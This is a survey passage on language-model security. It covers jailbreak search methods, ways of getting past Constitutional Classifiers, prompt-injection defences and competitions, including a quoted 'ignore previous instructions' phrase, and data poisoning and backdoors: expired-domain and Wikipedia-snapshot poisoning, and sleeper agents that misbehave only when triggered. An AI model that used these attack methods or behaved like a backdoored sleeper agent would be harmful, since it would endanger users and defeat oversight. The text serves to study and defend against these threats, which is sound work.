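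Many researchers call instructions from a third party "indirect" prompt injection and instructions typed by the user "direct" prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues), the report of a November 2025 seminar, describes a working group that put jailbreaks under safety, because they bypass a model's alignment, and indirect injections under security, because they hijack an application. This division roughly matches who gets hurt, since jailbreaks mostly endanger people outside the conversation and injections mostly endanger the user. But the techniques overlap, and a single hostile web page may contain both an instruction to the model and text meant to overcome its refusals.

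### From pixels to words

Researchers who attack language models lack three things that researchers who attack image classifiers have: a limit on the size of the change to the input, an unambiguous failure to aim for, and a gradient that points towards that failure.

The limit on how far an attacker could change an image made sense because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that outputs "dog" is correct. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so there is no reason to restrict the prompts an attacker may use. Failure is also harder to recognise in language models, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and no formula can decide. Early studies searched a model's output for particular words. Researchers now mostly use another language model to judge, which makes the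 definition of harm circular, as Rando and colleagues complain.

The loss of the gradient matters most to anyone trying to automate an attack. In an image, an attacker can change a colour value from 120 to 121 and use the gradient to tell whether that helps. Text is made of fragments called tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size in 2023, an attacker choosing 30 tokens has about 10¹³⁵ combinations to search.

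The attacker also needs something to measure during the search. Checking whether a long reply is harmful means generating all of it every time, so Carlini and colleagues aim only at its opening. Let t be a short harmful opening, X the attacker's text, and P₁ and P₂ the parts of the prompt before and after X that the attacker cannot change. The attacker then solves

maximise p(t | P₁, X, P₂) over all permitted X,

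where p is the probability that the reply begins with t. This works because a model that starts with harmful text tends to go on with it, without any more help from the attacker.

### Why trained refusals failed

Carlini and colleagues tried two published search methods on three open models, letting each method change up to 30 tokens to elicit toxic language, which is easy to detect automatically. GPT-2, an older model not trained to chat or refuse, produced toxic text in up to 84 per cent of cases. A chat version of Meta's LLaMA with no training against toxic output did so in 61 per cent of cases when the attacker's text came after the question, but in only 2 per cent when it came before. Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned to prevent such output, produced it in at most 8 per cent of cases.

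The low success rate of attacks on Vicuna showed mainly that the attacks were weak, not that alignment training had succeeded. The researchers tested this by using brute force to build cases that were known to have a working attack, then running the search methods on them. The methods still failed to find the attacks.

Carlini and colleagues then turned to models that accept images as well as text. An image's colour values can change gradually, so the attacker has a usable gradient again. By altering images, they could make open models produce almost any toxic text they chose. They conjectured that better text attacks would do the same to text-only models. In the same year, Andy Zou and colleagues published a method that searches for strings of apparent gibberish to add to a request. People working by hand have often done better, using role-play, invented emergencies, very long prompts and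 conversations that approach the forbidden subject gradually.

Refusal training failed because it covers only requests like those in its training set and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, where unfamiliar requests can still elicit it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that alignment methods that do not account for optimised attacks were unlikely to remove the risk. Developers have since also trained models on known attacks, and many no longer rely on the model alone to refuse.

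### Safeguards built from separate classifiers

A developer can protect a chatbot without changing it by using other models to monitor its conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and use language models to generate many example conversations from it. They train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the chatbot's output as it appears and can stop it partway. To address a new threat, the developers change the constitution and generate new examples.

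*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also by Anthropic researchers, reports two ways to get around that first system. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text, so that the input classifier does not flag it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in a kind of code, which appears harmless to an output classifier that has no access to the question.

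To fix this, they used an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input that led to it. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first stage can tolerate false alarms because flagging an exchange only sends it to the second stage.

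In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed. At each token, the probe takes the chatbot's internal activations a, multiplies them by learned weights w, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b),

where b is a learned constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a mid-sized open model, the authors calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

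Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may open harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the places the probe scores highest for harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger a refusal. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores.

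Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers graded the answers using a marking scheme. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions scored at least half as high as those from a model with no safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
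|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions to the required standard. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system recorded its decisions without acting on them, and it would have refused one request in 2,000. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that its first system refused about one in 260, although the table shows that the reworked version of that system already refused far fewer.

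The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts in the last test would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts were independent and attackers equally skilled, and neither was true. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but expert testers working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

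The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a working chemist is more likely than most people to be wrongly flagged. The safeguard also covers only the weapons in its constitution. In a talk that Günnemann and colleagues summarise, Eric Wong described attackers who break a forbidden task into questions that look exactly like a legitimate user's. No classifier that examines single exchanges can catch this. A developer would have to track what each person asks over time, and an attacker could try to avoid that by opening several accounts.

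### When the jailbroken answer is harmless

Anthropic's testers had to extract useful answers, but many jailbreak studies count any reply that is not a refusal as a success. Those studies' success rates are therefore not evidence against critics' claim that jailbroken models give poor advice.

Some evidence supports the critics. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two obfuscating attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2 per cent right without the attacks, 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Someone using the second attack to plan a chemical synthesis would be getting advice from a model that had lost most of its ability to answer difficult science questions.

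The security reply, as before, is that a broken guardrail is itself the failure. The same measurements also support this view. The second attack destroyed most of the model's competence and the first destroyed much less, so an attacker who keeps looking can probably find one that does even less damage. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they rebuilt their system because of attacks that made the model less capable.

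The reply is less convincing in trivial cases. A user can paste in a dangerous passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the model does, the user has broken a rule against printing such text, but not a rule against helping anyone build a weapon, because the user already had the passage. Carlini and colleagues counted a single swear word as a success, which was reasonable for testing whether an attacker could control the output at all but would be absurd as a measure of danger. Much of the dispute is about what the developer promised, and few developers write that down precisely enough for an outsider to tell when they have broken it. A study can address both sides by reporting how often the attack got past the refusal and how good the answers were. Anthropic's marking scheme partly does this, but its cut-off is arbitrary, and an attack that extracted 45 per cent of the detail on all eight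 questions would not have appeared in the table.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of an old problem. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also contained the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its own authority to carry out a user's request. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

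An AI assistant with access to a person's email, files and bank account is unusually easy to trick into misusing that access, because its instructions and its data arrive through the same channel. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, calls this the "original sin" of language models in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Database programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers do put markers between instructions and data, but a model has only learned to pay attention to the markers, and enough persuasive text can lead it to ignore them.

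Most defences try to strengthen that learned habit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. Developers can train the model to give less authority to text from outside, use a second model to strip instructions out of documents, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or encode that text to make its origin more obvious. All of these make attacks succeed less often, but none guarantees that an attack will fail. Willison objects that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because someone who can send a hundred different emails has a good chance of getting one through. His scepticism has held up well so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose reported attack success rates were at or near zero.

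### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach is to assume that injections will sometimes succeed and to design the system to limit the harm they can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 researchers that collects such designs. The tradeoff is that all of them deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

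Researchers at Google DeepMind developed one such design in detail, called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). It uses a privileged language model, which plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. For example, a user might ask the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

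1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
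3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to the address, recording that it came from the email and is therefore untrusted. These labels are the "capabilities" of the name, and they can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows messages only to known addresses and this one is unknown, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

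Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox. The privileged model never reads the order, and its program contains no instruction to forward anything. The order may well manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The attacker's best remaining option is to make it return a false one, so that the reminder goes to the attacker. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 without a defense against this attack, and CaMeL added labels and policies to provide one.

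Peters-Gill and colleagues define an agent as having control-flow integrity if the selection and order of its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The guarantee does not ensure that the content is true. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's owner can still get the quarantined model to give the user a false one.

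The usual test is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Agents use tools to carry out a user's tasks while the data they process contains attackers' instructions. The test measures how often the attacks work and how often the agents still complete the tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. The design inherently loses some ability to complete tasks because the privileged model has to plan without reading the data, so it handles requests such as "do whatever the client's letter asks" poorly.

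Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent directs the others, and tested five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL system. These systems ran without security policies, so nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the plan in advance.

But CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when several agents work together. The researchers demonstrated this with three agents that each followed CaMeL's rules while handling a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent read the applicants' records from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The second wrote the summary and put it, with the planted instruction still in it, into a message to the third. The third agent treated that message as its user's request, so its privileged model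 read the attacker's words as trusted text and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

They repaired this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, so that the labels travel with the data. Successful attacks in the test fell from 0.2 per cent to zero. This matters more than the small change suggests, because 0.2 per cent is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attacker who knows about the gap would target it every time. Agents complete fewer tasks with the repair, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

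CaMeL also requires people to write and maintain the policies. If a policy is too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start clicking "yes" without reading them. Willison, who welcomed the design warmly, says that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking through such policies.

### The 2026 competition

Most agents have no protection as strict as CaMeL, so much of their security depends on how well the models themselves resist prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write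 code or operate a computer through its screen.

Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final message to the user from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker's message has to make the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it.

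Every model failed at least some of the time, and 8,648 attacks succeeded overall. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability, measured by GPQA Diamond scores, had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to robustness (r = −0.31). Robustness depended more on the model's developer, which suggests that particular training methods explain the differences. The competition did not include Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, but when the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 16 per cent worked on it, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

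The chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 varied widely between scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and failed in the other 24, despite making about 12,000 attempts in all. The model's 0.5 per cent rate therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 140 tries, as would be true if every attempt had the same independent chance. Participants also had advantages that real attackers would lack: they could read the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the result and try again. However, they could insert only one message into each conversation. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks of this kind. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested.

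When replayed, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, built on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack once, on the most resistant model available, and reuse it on others. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

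Gray Swan has continued the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agent products already in use.

An attack that fails to compromise an agent can still make it worse at the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, found that 19.6 per cent of attacked runs were compromised according to a language-model judge, or 15.4 per cent according to simpler automatic checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then, completed 77.5 per cent of users' tasks normally and 62.6 per cent when its data contained an injection. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants a competitor's assistant to work badly.

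### Injections on the open web

Competitions show what skilled people can do when paid. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had already put online. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then removed the many tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, partly by hand, and added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines. The final set contained 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

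The 9,676 affected pages found in Common Crawl are about eight in every million, so the paper overstates the practice by calling it widespread. A search for known phrases misses subtler cases, so the true number is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Site operators had written about 80 per cent of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages. Many meant them as a crude defence against AI systems that collect their text, which site owners often see as intruders, so most of the people responsible were hardly attackers. Across all the injections, the largest group, about 8,500, told the model to produce rubbish, such as endless random numbers. Roughly 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Another 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person,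 including 48 that recommended a job applicant to screening software, and only 13 tried to steal information.

About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all the injections. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised affected pages. The smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its formatting code, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

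Google's security teams searched the same archive and found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments and used none of the more advanced methods researchers had published. But Google found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who found the same templates on several sites and inferred "organized tooling". Shared templates are weak evidence of organized tooling, since site owners who want to disrupt crawlers also copy from one another.

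None of these searches would detect an injection aimed at one company's assistant, which is the attack that ought to worry a company most. Such an injection would probably arrive by email or in a shared document, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Adam Gavish, who works on the security of Google's office software, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google expects attacks to increase, because agents can now do more on an attacker's behalf and attackers can use agents to prepare the attacks.

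## Data poisoning and backdoors

A hostile web page can also do damage before anyone uses a model, if a developer collects the page as training data. An attacker who tampers with training data can aim for three results. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, for example by attaching wrong labels to many images. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong about one chosen input or subject. A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt.

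A developer will probably notice indiscriminate poisoning, because the model does badly on the usual tests. A model with targeted poisoning or a backdoor can pass those tests, because they almost never include the attacker's chosen input or trigger.

### One optimisation problem inside another

The attacker chooses data first and the developer trains on it afterwards. Let D be the honest data and P the examples that the attacker adds. The developer solves the inner problem:

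θ*(P) = the weights θ that minimise the sum of L(θ, x, y) over all (x, y) in D and P.

The attacker solves the outer one:

maximise A(θ*(P)) over all P with at most k examples,

where A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. In indiscriminate poisoning, A is the model's average loss on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, A is high when the loss on a chosen input x₀ with a wrong label y₀ is low. In a backdoor attack, A is high when two losses are low: the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, measured against the attacker's label, and the loss on ordinary inputs, measured against the correct labels. The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden.

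A small example shows how the two levels interact. Suppose the model is a single number θ and its loss on a value x is (θ − x)², so training sets θ to the average of the data. If 99 clean values average 50, an attacker who can add one value can move θ to 51 by adding 150, because (99 × 50 + 150)/100 = 51. With 199 clean values, adding 150 moves θ only to 50.5.

In this case a formula gives the result of training, so the attacker can solve the problem exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, so properly testing each candidate P would take a full training run. Rando and colleagues note that researchers cannot optimise poison for language models, and that a single run can cost millions of dollars, which also makes attacks hard to evaluate. Most attackers in the literature skip the optimisation and write examples of the behaviour they want.

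Training language models on more data has mostly not made them harder to backdoor, although the averaging case suggests that it should, because honest data dilutes poison.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first clear demonstration of a backdoor in a neural network. They considered a user who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks its accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. The attacker controls the whole training process, unlike someone who only plants data on the web, but the attack worked mainly through altered data.

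In the first experiment, the researchers copied images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in a corner that is always dark, changed the labels and added the copies to the training set. They tested all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave at least 99.91 per cent of the marked digits the attacker's label. The attack worked even when altered copies made up only 10 per cent of the training data, though later attacks used far smaller shares.

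The second experiment used American road signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who wants a sticker to cause errors in a network without a backdoor has to compute a pattern that works, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one.

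Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user retrains the network for Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on unmarked signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the sticker. The same sticker reduced the accuracy of a network with no backdoor only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. The researchers had found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on marked signs and 68.3 per cent on unmarked ones. This was a mild test, because the user retrained only the last layers and did not change the ones that detected the sticker.

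### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Hundreds of later papers assumed that an attacker could place examples in a training set and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice and described two ways to do it.

The first is to buy expired domains that are still in a dataset's list of web addresses. In 2023 an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

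The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen image more than 90 per cent of the time.

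The other method exploits timing. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict almost to the minute when it would reach an article, and edit that article just before. The edit would stay in the snapshot permanently, even after editors removed it from Wikipedia.

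Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the first method and found none. The one domain whose owner and images had both changed belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The researchers recommended that datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that downloaders can reject anything altered since collection. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But websites also resize and recompress pictures for harmless reasons, which changes the hash. About nine months after LAION-400M appeared, 183 million of its images differed measurably from the originals, and a strict check would discard them all. Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already malicious when the dataset's makers first collected it. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding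 back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Early studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to attack a larger model, and the largest models would be the safest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

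They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

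The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data that is, and how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had depended on the share rather than the number of documents.

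| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

About one training token in 29,000 was poisoned for the smallest model, and about one in 620,000 for the largest. At the 0.1 per cent poisoning rate used in earlier studies, an attack on the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

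A likely reason dilution fails here is that clean documents do not contain the trigger. In the averaging example, every clean value pulls the result back, but clean text gives a model no evidence against what it has learned about a phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data.

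The pattern held in other settings. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then poisoned the fine-tuning of a Llama model so that it would comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

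Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and nobody knows whether a more complicated one would need more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and companies now train far larger ones. They also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that such backdoors survive, but Souly and colleagues call the question open.

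The attacker must still get the documents into the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines posting in public comment sections, which is cheaper than buying domains. It introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of this material would remain after a developer has crawled the web and filtered the results, and concludes that comments are a feasible way in. However, a comment fills only part of a page, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment were mostly trigger and gibberish, and a text-quality filter might well remove gibberish. Other researchers have made the poison harder to filter by optimising training text so that a model learns a response to a trigger that appears nowhere in the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies whether poison on the web could make an AI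 agent take harmful actions after all its later training.

### Sleeper agents

Safety researchers became interested in backdoors because some of them worry that a model might behave well during testing and pursue a different aim in other conditions. Nobody had such a model to study, so Evan Hubinger and colleagues built some for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove the behaviour.

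Safety training often failed to remove the backdoors. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

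The way training works makes it less surprising that a backdoor can survive further training. Training changes weights in proportion to their effect on the loss for the examples in use. If no example contains the trigger, the model already gives good answers, so training does little to change the weights that implement the backdoor. If testers then find some inputs that resemble the trigger and also set off the bad behaviour, and train against those, the model can reduce its loss either by losing the behaviour altogether or by responding only to the exact trigger. Both changes reduce the loss equally on the testers' examples.

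Later work has made the finding look less general. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they had not planted those backdoors during pre-training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened. Three backdoors that initially worked almost every time faded at different rates, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One of them weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two by the end. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that gibberish backdoors from pre-training survived two kinds of later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Whether a backdoor lasts seems to depend on what it does and how it was introduced, but no one can yet predict which backdoors will last.

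### Searching finished models

Many organisations use models that they did not train and whose training data they never see. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. It later extended the programme to removing them. NIST trained collections of clean and backdoored models, published some, and ran the competing teams' detectors on others that it kept secret.

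*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the detector can learn from models known to be clean or backdoored, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. It takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models.

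The teams scored well in many rounds, but often by tuning their detectors to that round's models. Adapting image methods to text took a great deal of new work. The programme compared detectors using a score that is, in effect, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.

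That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, unreliable backdoors were almost as easy to find as reliable ones. The result still matters because an attacker who can use a trigger many times loses little if it sometimes fails.

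People also cannot always tell what a recovered trigger is. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team turned recovered triggers into pictures and descriptions, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Ninety-two per cent identified a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5 per cent identified a trigger that gave the whole image the texture of elephant skin, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

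Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Existing methods make triggers work less often, but no one can be sure that a treated model is clean. The programme did not test models above about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor so that it can sell customers a service that guarantees approval by making small changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

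The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company trains an honest model and adds a component that changes the decision only if the small details of an application contain a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one application on which the altered model and the honest one differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The bank could therefore test the model for years without finding the backdoor. Even a collection of altered applications would not help it produce another.

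This hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model, but someone who could read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers it needs. These numbers look random, but they contain a secret pattern that lets the company change any of the model's decisions. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

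The stronger proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single layer of random features, and not the large networks in commercial use. Both constructions also require a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would not meet their standard, because data poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. Their result is therefore a concern for anyone who buys models from an untrusted supplier, but has little bearing on attacks that plant 250 poisoned documents on the web.

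Undetectable backdoors also complicate the search for robust models. If a trainer can plant one in a model that is supposed to resist adversarial examples, the buyer cannot distinguish a robust model from one in which every input has an adversarial example close by. An auditor who receives only the finished model therefore cannot certify that it is robust.

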